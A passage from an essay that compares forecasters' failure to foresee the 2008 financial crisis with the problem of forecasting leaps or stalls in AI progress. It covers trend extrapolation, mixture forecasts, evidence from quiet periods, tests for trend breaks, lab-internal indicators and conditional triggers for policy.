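American house prices peaked in 2006. By mid-2007, defaults on subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) had brought down several lenders and hedge funds. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, credit became scarce around the world, and the deepest downturn since the 1930s followed.

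### What forecasters expected

In October 2007, months after the first failures, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York predicted that the American economy would grow by 2.6% in 2008. It shrank by 3.3%, according to *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011), an account from inside the bank. The error was 5.9 percentage points. Judging by past errors, the forecast had a 70% chance of being within 1.3 points of the truth. In April 2008, the same economists' forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was too low by 4.4 points, or more than 6 million people.

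They considered a recession possible, but until the autumn of 2008 they put the chance of one as deep as the one that happened at no more than 15%. Private forecasters made much the same errors. Inflation forecasts, however, were about as accurate as usual.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose job includes warning countries of such dangers, did no better. Its Independent Evaluation Office found in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) that the IMF's main message stayed optimistic until October 2007. In the summer of 2008, shortly before Lehman failed, IMF managers were still saying that the United States had "avoided a hard landing".

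The IMF had warned for years that foreigners might pull out of American assets and the dollar might crash. When the crisis came, investors instead bought dollars for safety. The IMF's economists were right to worry about imbalances in the world economy, but they expected a different crisis.

### Why the indicators looked healthy

Output, unemployment and inflation measure how an economy is doing now. The danger before 2008 came from how banks had paid for their assets. Suppose a bank owns $100 of mortgages, bought with $96 of borrowed money and $4 of its own capital. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is 25. If the mortgages lose 1% of their value, the bank has $99 of assets and $3 of capital, so its leverage rises to 33. To get back to 25, it has to sell $24 of mortgages, leaving $75 of assets. A 1% fall in price therefore makes the bank sell about a quarter of what it owns, and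 when many banks sell at once, the price falls again. Banks had also borrowed much of the money for short periods, so lenders could decline to renew the loans.

The same arithmetic makes a bank look safer during a boom. If the mortgages gain 1%, capital rises to $5 and leverage falls to about 20. The bank can then borrow another $24 to buy more mortgages, which helps push prices up but leaves the bank with more to lose if they fall. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that some of the IMF's balance-sheet analysis was misleading because it did not account for the bubble in asset prices.

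Default rates had the same flaw. Homeowners rarely default while prices are rising, because they can sell or refinance. Yet in April 2006, as unconventional mortgages took a growing share of the market, the IMF reasoned that because few homeowners had defaulted in the past, a slower housing market would do limited harm to banks.

Better data would not have helped much. The evaluators concluded that figures on credit growth, leverage and household debt were available, but that IMF staff ignored or misread them. In April 2008, without any new access to data, the IMF estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion. Its economists lacked a way to connect the figures. Their standard model treated money and asset markets in only the most rudimentary way, so it could hardly show how trouble at banks would spread. Stress tests measured whether banks could survive a shock, but typically left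 out the effects of the banks' reactions to it.

In November 2008 the Queen asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. Besley and Hennessy (2009) replied for the British Academy in *The Global Financial Crisis* that most people had been doing their own jobs well by the usual standards, but nobody was responsible for the risk to the system as a whole. One big bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers. The Bank of England had kept inflation low, as it was supposed to, and low inflation gave no sign of an overheating economy.

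The Great Moderation, two decades of steady growth, made matters worse because forecasters based their error ranges on it. If errors were normally distributed with the spread seen in those decades, the New York Fed's miss on 2008 growth would be 4.7 standard deviations, with a chance of about one in 800,000. Doubling the assumed spread raises the chance to about one in 100. A later New York Fed analysis found that economists who treated the calm as permanent could have greatly underestimated the risk of a Great Recession.

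The calm also helped cause the danger. Potter quotes two Goldman Sachs economists who wrote in 1997 that longer periods of growth bring more leverage and complacency, which lead to worse financial trouble when a recession comes. On that view, each quiet year made the economy more fragile while counting as evidence of stability in the forecasters' models.

Agreement among forecasters was also falsely reassuring. The New York Fed's forecasts were close to the average forecast of more than 50 business economists, but these forecasters used similar data and ideas. At the IMF, several senior staff members told the evaluators that voicing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career".

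### The people who did warn

Besley and Hennessy told the Queen that many people had foreseen a crisis, but that nobody had foreseen its exact form, its timing or its ferocity. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, came close to predicting the form. At a conference in August 2005 he argued that financiers had growing incentives to take risks, and that low interest rates would make this worse. He warned that a loss of confidence could then freeze the market in which banks lend to one another, as happened two years later.

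The IMF put Rajan's speech on its website and did nothing more with it. Most staff told the evaluators this was because colleagues had thought his scenario improbable, while some said that others at the IMF resented his taking the lead on finance. Rajan had called the downturn a low-probability event that would be very costly. He gave no date, and anyone who judged his warning by the growth figures for 2006 would have thought him wrong.

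Such warnings are easy to find afterwards. In a 2019 speech, *Models only get you so far*, Potter said that numerous signals had been available before 2008. But to know whether a signal is useful, one must also count the times it appeared and no crisis followed.

### Can anyone predict a crisis?

Ordinary economic forecasts almost never predict recessions, whether or not a financial crisis is involved. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 years, counting each country's years separately. The table shows how the average private forecast performed as each year approached.

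| When economists made the forecast | Recessions missed (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 |
| April of the year itself | 69 | 27 |
| October of the year itself | 35 | 33 |

The IMF's own forecasts missed 147 in the first row, so official economists had no advantage.

The count slightly overstates the forecasters' failure, because a single-number forecast can hide a known risk. Someone who saw a 70% chance of 3% growth and a 30% chance of a 3% fall would report an average of 1.2% growth, and would be counted as missing the recession. But most forecasters don't seem to have seen even a raised risk that early. Their forecasts for recession years began very close to their forecasts for other years, and they then cut the recession-year forecasts in a series of steps that were each too small.

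Forecasters missed booms as well. An and colleagues looked at years when a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its average, and found that even forecasts made in December of those years were about 1.5 percentage points too low. A tendency to keep forecasts close to normal can explain why forecasters missed both recessions and booms, which consistent optimism or pessimism can't. Todd's AI forecasts seem to show the same tendency, since they split the difference between the old trend and the new one.

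Economists have also tried to predict crises from their supposed causes. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, asked why some of 107 countries suffered more than others. They measured severity by how each country's output, stock market, credit rating and exchange rate changed in 2008. They tested more than 60 possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including bank regulation, credit growth, house prices and trade deficits. Only how much a country's stock market had risen beforehand reliably predicted how badly it did.

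Explaining which countries suffered should have been easier than predicting the crisis, since Rose and Spiegel already knew that it had happened and when. They argued that if the usual indicators could not do this, an early-warning system that also had to get the date right was unlikely to succeed.

Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Predictable Financial Crises*, which covers 50 crises in 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. Credit growth alone predicted crises poorly. They repeated an earlier analysis by Schularick and Taylor, in which an unusually large rise in credit (one standard deviation) added only 2.8 percentage points to the chance of a crisis over five years.

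The combination of fast credit growth and fast-rising asset prices was much more informative. Greenwood and colleagues put a country in a "red zone" when its credit growth over three years was in the top fifth of their records and its asset price growth was in the top third. For households, that meant debt rising by more than 7.6% of GDP and house prices by more than about 13% after inflation. They also defined a red zone for businesses, based on company debt and share prices. A country's chance of a crisis within three years was 7% in normal times, 37% in the household red zone and 45% in the business red zone.

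The United States was in the household red zone every year from 2002 to 2006. Allowing for conditions in other countries, Greenwood and colleagues estimated that the risk of a US financial crisis rose from 31% to 51% over those years. Their estimates were very different from the New York Fed's forecasts. The thresholds work about as well when calculated using only data available at the time.

Including other countries also helps to explain Rose and Spiegel's failure, since they had left out how crises spread between countries. Germany was nowhere near the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. This put Germany's risk of a crisis at 37%, and it had one in 2008.

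The red zone is much less useful for timing. The chance of a crisis in the first year after a household signal was 14%. A constant 14% chance each year would give a 36% chance over three years, close to the 37% that Greenwood and colleagues found. So the signal shows that a country is vulnerable but is very little help in predicting which of the next three years will bring the crisis. After a business signal, a severe contraction never came in the first year, but one came within four years 40% of the time.

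### The price of false alarms

A more sensitive alarm catches more crises but is wrong more often. Greenwood and colleagues' figures show how steep this trade-off is:

| When the alarm sounds | Crises it preceded | Alarms followed by a crisis within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and households both in the red zone | 7 of 44 | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Either in the red zone | 32 of 50 | 61 of 170 (36%) |
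| Either past looser thresholds | 41 of 50 | 103 of 515 (20%) |

Even the American signals before 2008 score poorly by this method. The crisis began in 2007, so the signals of 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms because they came more than three years early. An official who acted on them would have appeared wrong for several years.

Greenwood and colleagues think false alarms may do little harm, because economies grew at a fairly normal rate after red-zone signals that no crisis followed. But that mostly shows what happens when a boom runs on and ends harmlessly, not how much growth a government would have lost by stopping it. Richter, Schularick and Wachtel point out that some credit booms respond to real improvements in the economy, and that cutting those short could do economic harm in the long run.

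### What would correspond to leverage in AI?

The scores of released models correspond to economic output. They show what labs have already achieved, and they arrive late because labs hold back finished models. Accurate output figures also came late. Early estimates showed only a mild fall in American output in 2008, but Potter notes that revisions over the next three years brought the figure to −3.3%.

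Leverage mattered because it determined how much banks would have to adjust when prices changed. For an AI leap, the nearest equivalent is what a lab could already do but hasn't, such as using chips it already has for a large training run or scaling up ideas it has tried only in small experiments. For a stall, the equivalent is how much of today's progress depends on something that can't continue.

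| Before 2008 | Before an AI leap | Before an AI stall |
|---|---|---|
| Output and inflation | Scores of released models | Scores of released models |
| Leverage | Unused chips and untried ideas | Gains from a method that is nearly used up |
| Short-term funding | The decision to start a large run | Lenders' willingness to keep paying |
| Forced sales that cause more sales | AI that speeds up AI research | Weaker models, less revenue, fewer chips |

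A hidden build-up would look like what gw thinks happened at OpenAI: its base models stayed flat because the company spent about two years gathering chips and ideas before it could use them in pretraining.

Suppose better chips and algorithms together multiply a lab's effective compute by 15 each year. If the lab waits three years between large runs, it starts the next run with about 3,400 times the effective compute of the last, compared with 15 times if it waits one year. On the logarithmic scale used in scaling laws, the three-year increase is three times as large as the one-year increase.

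Flat scores are therefore ambiguous, as low default rates were. A lab with flat scores may have run out of ways to improve, or it may be building up what it needs for a large improvement. To tell which, an outsider needs to know what happened to the inputs during the flat period.

In a March 2025 article, Todd predicted that pretraining, RL, test-time compute, and the software that lets models act as agents would all keep producing progress through 2028. So far they have, though his benchmark forecasts were too low. Like the credit indicators, his forecast was a better guide to the conditions for a large change than to its size or date.

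### Where the comparison breaks down

Labs produce most leaps in AI on purpose, whereas nobody planned the 2008 crisis. A company decides to train a better model, sets aside the chips months ahead and watches the loss fall during training, so its staff may already know about a leap that surprises the public. No group of insiders was tracking the financial crisis toward an expected date.

Before 2008, much of the information was available, but economists failed to put it together. AI labs, by contrast, keep many of the most useful figures secret. More disclosure would therefore help AI forecasters directly, though it might have achieved little in 2006. New abilities would still surprise forecasters.

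Another difference is that bankers and regulators were reassuring in 2007, whereas AI companies tell everyone to expect upheaval. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists in a lecture at the IMF's annual meeting to expect significant and rapid change, as he recounts in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). Company leaders' forecasts have been fairly accurate recently, allowing for some delay. But the IMF went wrong partly because its staff deferred to national authorities who had better data and impressive reputations. Lab leaders have the same advantages, as well as a commercial interest in being believed.

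A bigger difficulty is that AI has had perhaps two or three clear trend breaks, all recent and at only a few companies. Greenwood and colleagues could estimate a 37% or 45% risk because they had 50 crises to learn from. With only two breaks, an indicator that is on half the time would precede both by chance one time in four, so nobody can yet calculate the odds of a leap from the size of a lab's unused resources.

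Rapid change is also normal in AI. Economists who extended the trend in 2007 predicted growth, but a slump followed. Forecasters who extend the trend in AI already expect large gains every year, and they usually misjudge the speed of progress rather than its direction.

Finally, in a financial crisis each forced sale makes the next more likely. Most leaps in AI progress don't sustain themselves this way. A backlog of chips and ideas gives a lab one burst of progress, and then the lab has to find improvements at the usual rate again.

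The possible exception is the loop that Croxton describes, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. If that loop became self-sustaining, AI progress would resemble the 2008 crisis much more closely. Among the failures Potter lists, economists gave too little weight to the feedback between finance and the rest of the economy. The AI Futures Project may have made a similar mistake, since its model gave a very low probability to the speed-up that METR later reported. Still, each cycle requires experiments and training runs that take weeks or months, so outsiders should have more time to notice the loop than they had to react after Lehman failed.

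### A stall could be just as surprising

The 2008 comparison gives no more reason to expect a leap in AI than a stall. It appeals to people who expect a leap because it seems to show that an enormous change can come while the indicators look calm. But the change in 2008 was a collapse, and An and colleagues found that forecasters miss large changes in both directions.

The causes of a stall could build up while scores were still rising. Labs would go on releasing models they had already trained, and RL could keep improving them until its share of compute stopped growing. Progress would then slow for reasons that no one could have seen in the previous year's scores. A lab in that position would have little reason to announce the slowdown, particularly if it needed to borrow.

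After the autumn's fall in AI shares, the comparison with 2008 looks most literal in how AI is financed. Suppliers that profit from the AI boom have guaranteed some of the borrowing behind it. Before 2008, people also believed that financial engineering had moved risk to those best able to bear it.

AI borrowing alone is unlikely to put the United States in the business red zone. That would require business debt to rise by more than 9% of GDP in three years, which in an economy of roughly $30 trillion is about $2.7 trillion beyond the borrowing that keeps pace with growth. Most individual AI financings reported in 2026 were in the tens of billions. But investors could stop paying for larger training runs without a banking crisis, so a low reading on this indicator is weak evidence against an AI stall.

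People announced a stall in late 2024 and again after GPT-5, but overall capability kept rising. A stall could still happen, just as American banks could still fail after the quiet years that followed 2002. If it does, the early warnings will have been right only if they identified a weakness that was already present and later caused the stall.

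## How to forecast when progress is uneven

Nobody can yet calculate when the next leap in AI will come, but forecasters can estimate how likely different outcomes are and how new evidence should change those estimates. The best method depends mainly on whether AI can already do some of the task being forecast and on how long the present rate of progress is likely to last.

### Extending a trend or starting from the task

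The simplest method is to extend a trend. This requires no theory of how AI works, and it has done reasonably well on benchmark questions a year ahead. Its weakness is that whatever drives the trend can stop. Ge and colleagues point out that for METR's exponential trend, this would mean a halt in new breakthroughs.

Trends also exist only for things people already measure. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, notes that the table left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, the abilities that people associated with AI nine years later.

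For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil recommends forecasting from the difficulty of the task. The human brain shows that about 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough for any mental task a person can do, and that about 10²⁴ operations are enough to learn it by the age of 30. Labs already have that much computing power, and enough data for most tasks. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and physical limits imply that this took far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations.

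Erdil assumed that finding such an algorithm would take somewhere between the total computation people had already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵ operations, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If that total grew a thousandfold by 2030, it would cover 3 of the 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He then argued that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 was significantly higher, because labs can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

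The answer depends heavily on an upper limit that nobody knows. Lowering the limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ raises the estimate from 20% to 30%. But the method can give a chance above zero to something that has never happened, which a trend line through a row of zeros can't.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports one such row of zeros. It tested how well models design experiments in AI research, and another model classified 540 of the solutions. None contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so the tasks may not call for invention. Either way, the results show no trend that could be used to forecast the first invention.

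### Mixing several rates of growth

Where a trend does exist, the main question is how fast it will continue. METR measured a time horizon of about 27 hours in November 2026. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after a year it will be 27 × 2^(12/d) hours:

| Doubling time | Why it might apply | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Progress slows to half its old pace | 49 hours |
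| 7 months | METR's original trend returns | 89 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's latest trend continues | 272 hours |

A mixture forecast gives each of these growth regimes a weight. Each also needs some room for error, because measured horizons are uncertain and progress is never perfectly steady. Suppose the result in each regime is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Three sets of invented weights then give these forecasts:

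| Weights for 14, 7 and 3.6 months | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, 35%, 20% | 75 hours | 35 to 270 hours |
| One-third each | 93 hours | 39 to 340 hours |
| 20%, 35%, 45% | 130 hours | 45 to 370 hours |

The median rises by a factor of 1.7 from the first row to the last, but the top of the range rises by much less. So people who disagree about which rate is most likely can still roughly agree on how extreme the outcome might be.

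A forecaster could instead average the three rates and draw a single trend. With the weights in the last row, that trend also reaches 130 hours, but with the same allowance for error, its 80% range is only 78 to 219 hours. If one of the three rates is right, the outcome will fall outside that range about 63% of the time, rather than the intended 20%. The average gives a good central estimate but understates the chance of extreme outcomes, because it describes a growth rate the forecaster doesn't really expect.

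Forecasters should update the weights as new measurements arrive. Suppose the three regimes start with equal weights and predict horizons of 36, 49 and 86 hours in six months. If METR then measures a horizon of 80 hours, the weights should move to about 9%, 30% and 61%, so that one measurement would make the fast regime the most likely without ruling out the middle one.

The weights are still a matter of judgment, although the limit on RL spending that *METR Time Horizons* describes is a reason to keep some weight on slower growth. The example also assumes that one rate lasts all year. Doubling every 3.6 months for six months and then every 14 months for the next six would give 115 hours. The true rate may also not be on the list, for example if progress suddenly leaps or completely stalls.

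### What a quiet year shows

When months pass without a leap, people start to say that progress has slowed. How much should a quiet period change a forecaster's mind? Suppose that leaps come at random, with an average gap of m months. The chance of seeing none in T months is then

e^(−T/m)

The table compares a world where leaps come every 18 months on average with a slower one where they come every 36.

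| Time without a leap | Chance if every 18 months | Chance if every 36 months | Odds in favour of "slowing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 51% | 72% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Two years | 26% | 51% | 1.9 to 1 |

Someone who initially thought the two worlds equally likely should give the slower one a 58% probability after one quiet year and 66% after two. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the slower world would take almost seven quiet years. A year with at least one leap is also weak evidence, favouring the faster world by only 1.7 to 1.

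OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved in the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. By the same arithmetic, this is evidence of 2.5 to 1 in favour of slowing. A forecaster who began with even odds would have put the probability of slowing at 71% just before the loss started to fall steeply.

The model assumes that leaps come independently at a constant average rate, and that everyone notices them when they happen and agrees on what counts as one. The assumption of agreement is weaker than it seems. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale measures AI improvement in equal units, the way degrees Celsius measure warming. Whether a model counts as a leap or a small step can therefore depend on the measure used.

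Large models don't come out at random, so the other assumptions don't hold. Suppose leaps came on a fixed schedule, either every 18 months or every 36. The first year after a leap would be quiet in both cases, so it wouldn't help a forecaster tell which schedule was right, but two quiet years would rule out the 18-month one. A forecaster who knows roughly when the next large model is due should give little weight to the absence of a leap before that date and much more to its absence afterward.

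A leap can also become more likely the longer it takes, if a lab is gathering chips and ideas in the meantime. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) worries that policymakers relax during a plateau and stop trusting the people who warned them, while computing power gets cheaper and companies build AI into more products. The next advance can then spread faster than the last while governments are less ready for it. Leicht recommends that governments hire experts and give them the access to follow the field, because that is useful whether or not any particular forecast comes true.

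### Scenarios and worldviews

Some forecasters describe several futures in detail instead of choosing one rate of progress. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the first, progress stalls, and AI can do tasks that take people hours but is unreliable and needs a lot of supervision. In the second, progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, progress continues, and AI can complete many professional tasks that take people a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at mental work.

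Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and report little agreement among experts about which is most likely. Scenarios without probabilities can't be wrong, and readers can pick the one they find most comfortable. But scenarios describe things that a growth rate leaves out, such as whether AI can learn on the job. Seeing which parts of them go out of date is also informative. For example, METR's 27-hour measurement means that AI can already do longer well-specified tasks than the first scenario describes, though much of that scenario's description of reliability still applies.

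In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI can learn many jobs only by doing them in real organisations, which limits how fast it can develop. No single yes-or-no question can capture that claim. He proposed testing whole worldviews by having people who hold different ones each list the signs they expect, collect the data and then judge which view fits better.

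The two of them named some signs. Narayanan said his view would change significantly if, within a year or two, a general-purpose assistant could book flights and send emails well enough that people wanted to use it. He would also be impressed by an agent that did this work reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written soon after OpenAI announced o3, gives a longer list of indicators. It describes a fast path, on which AI could replace people in nearly all economic activity within about four years, and a slow path, on which AI has no drastic effect by 2035. The fast path requires at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, while the slow path has one only every few years. By the formula for quiet periods, a year without a breakthrough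 is 1.9 times as likely on a slow path with one every three years as on a fast path with one a year.

On the fast path, most of the other signs should have appeared by the end of 2026. Some clearly have, including useful agents and rapidly growing spending on data centers. Success at messy tasks with no clear right answer is harder to confirm, as METR's borderline grades for AI-designed research suggest. Mixed results like these are the main difficulty in testing worldviews, because each side can emphasise the signs that suit it. Agreeing beforehand on how much each sign counts would reduce this problem.

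### Telling a trend break from noise

A chart with few points often seems to bend even when the trend is steady. Ho and colleagues measured how often this happens by simulating AI progress with and without an acceleration. They fitted a line with one bend to the capability scores and counted an acceleration if the slope increased enough. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, but they also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations without one.

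If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and the method always detects a doubling, an alarm should raise that chance only to about 23%. A second alarm from an independent measure would raise it to about 43%. In practice, measures are rarely independent, because they all use the same models and many of the same benchmarks.

Forecasters can cut down on false alarms by fixing the test before they see the data. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose such a test for whether AI is speeding up its own development. They calculate a company's normal pace, r₀, from its capability scores in a fixed past period. For a new model n they calculate

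r = (C_n − C_earlier) / (t_n − t_earlier)

where C is the capability score and t is the release date of the new model and of an earlier one from the same company. The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times r₀ and the two models came out at least three months apart.

They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. It scored 161 on Anthropic's internal index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, a pace of 43.6 points a year. The baseline pace, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. Anthropic's pace was therefore 2.7 times the baseline, well short of the threshold. Measuring from Opus 4.6 instead would have given a ratio of 3.3, but that model came out only two months before Mythos.

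The baseline has to stay fixed because a moving one can hide steady acceleration. If progress got 50% faster every year, no year would look remarkable compared with the one before, but after four years the pace would be about five times the original.

The test has weaknesses, some of which Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. A company could delay a release to stay under the limit, and a high ratio doesn't show that AI caused it. Using only two models also makes the result noisy. If the scores of Mythos and Opus 4.5 were each off by 2 points in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 2.0 or as high as 3.3. The threshold of five is also very high. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to reach it, and the test would miss the doubling that METR later reported at Anthropic. It is better suited to triggering emergency rules than to detecting a change early.

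Forecasters can also check whether a bend in the trend improves predictions. A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore fitted several kinds of curve to part of the data and scored them on the rest. On the three metrics that showed an acceleration, two separate straight lines predicted the held-out data best.

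A trend can break clearly on one measure and not on another. Jaffe and Sherburn had 20 models and 24 human experts direct experiments on eight research tasks, while a separate AI wrote the code. They measured how much less computing time a model needed than the best expert to reach the same result. This saving doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since then, a highly statistically significant break. They also measured the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time. It doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break.

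Both measures come from the same experiments, but over a year the first implies a 16-fold improvement and the second less than a twofold one. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and don't offer it as a forecast. A forecaster who looked only at the second measure would have had no reason to change the date.

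A total can grow faster each year even when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from the leading AI companies' revenue. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an 8-fold annual rate in early 2026, mainly because Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and becoming a larger part of the total. If a company with 10% of revenue grows tenfold a year and the rest grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither growth rate has changed. Plotting each company separately shows whether any of them has sped up.

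### Leading indicators and who has them

The most useful early signs of a change of pace are mostly inside the labs:

| Indicator | What it could reveal early | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the newest base model | How strong the next model is likely to be | Labs, which have published a few figures |
| Scores of unreleased models | A change of pace before the public sees it | Labs, and sometimes outside testers |
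| Speed of research | Whether AI is helping to build better AI | Labs |
| Chip orders and data centers | How large training runs could become | Labs, suppliers and, roughly, outsiders |

Outsiders get some access to companies' internal models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and saw non-public information about how the companies used them. But readers usually have to take the results on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, none of which the public could see in full.

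In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider AI's effect on the speed of AI research the most important early sign of a rapid gain. They think labs are best placed to track this effect, but that a lab has little reason to be the only one publishing data on it, because competitors might benefit and regulators might react. They suggest that the industry agree on common measurements. They also think yearly assessments will be too slow if large changes come before 2030.

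This is one of the few points Cotra and Narayanan agreed on. Cotra asked him to imagine internal lab records showing AI leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said such records would be very strong evidence against his expectation of gradual change, and that he supported making companies more transparent.

### Conditional forecasts and triggers

A forecast is more useful if the forecaster states what would change it. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The figure rose to 18% if AI first outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. If the superforecasters were consistent, they gave that condition at most a 44% chance, because 18% of anything larger would exceed 8%.

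A good conditional forecast names a source, a number and a date. For example, using invented probabilities, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that METR will measure a time horizon above 150 hours by the end of 2027 if OpenAI reports a base model with a loss of 0.72 or lower by the end of April that year, and a 30% chance if OpenAI reports only higher losses. Readers would know by May which probability applied. The forecaster should also say what happens to the forecast if OpenAI publishes nothing, or if METR has no tasks long enough to measure 150 hours.

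Sarma and colleagues want forecasts to be conditional on decisions as well, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't judge whether a new policy would lower it. They also recommend triggers, which are observable events that an organisation agrees in advance to act on. Two of their examples are AI completing software projects that take several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either should make planners reconsider any strategy that depends on having a long time.

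A trigger has to come early enough to leave time to act. Suppose a government wants new safeguards in place by the time AI can do a month of skilled work, about 167 hours, and needs nine months to prepare them. If horizons double every d months, it has to start when they reach

167 / 2^(9/d) hours

If the doubling time is seven months, the trigger is 68 hours. If it is 3.6 months, the trigger is 30 hours, barely above the 27 that METR has already measured, and a government that waited for the 68-hour trigger would be more than four months late. Cheap steps that are easy to reverse, such as hiring experts, can have an early trigger, but expensive ones need stronger evidence because acting on a false alarm would cost more.

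### Are wide ranges useless?

A range as wide as 39 to 340 hours can look like ignorance, and date forecasts are often even wider. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord discusses Kokotajlo's forecast at the time of when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. Its 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen".

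Ord thinks that is a fairly good summary, but that two common reactions to it are mistakes. One is to pick whichever date one likes from the range. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because that is more likely. The other is to wait until the experts agree, which may not happen before the event.

A wide forecast range is also enough for some decisions. With equal weights on the three growth regimes, there is about an 89% chance that the time horizon will exceed a 40-hour working week within a year. A company deciding whether to prepare for week-long tasks can therefore do so without knowing which regime is right. For month-long tasks, the chance ranges from 20% to 42% across the three sets of weights, so the decision depends on how much harm being unprepared would do.

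Ord argues that slow projects can still be worthwhile for individuals because it is uncertain when transformative AI will arrive. He gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, which is roughly how long a book takes to be written, published and read widely enough to have an effect. A book begun now would probably be in time. He wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival, but thinks people already working on AI's risks may be focusing too much on that possibility.

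A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* accepts the wide range but thinks that most people should still focus on short timelines. Holding both views can be reasonable, because where to focus depends on how much good a person can do in each case as well as how likely each case is. Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current US presidential term. At those odds, work that helps only if AI arrives in that term is a better choice than work that helps only if it arrives later, provided the first would do more than 2.6 times as much good in the case where it helps.
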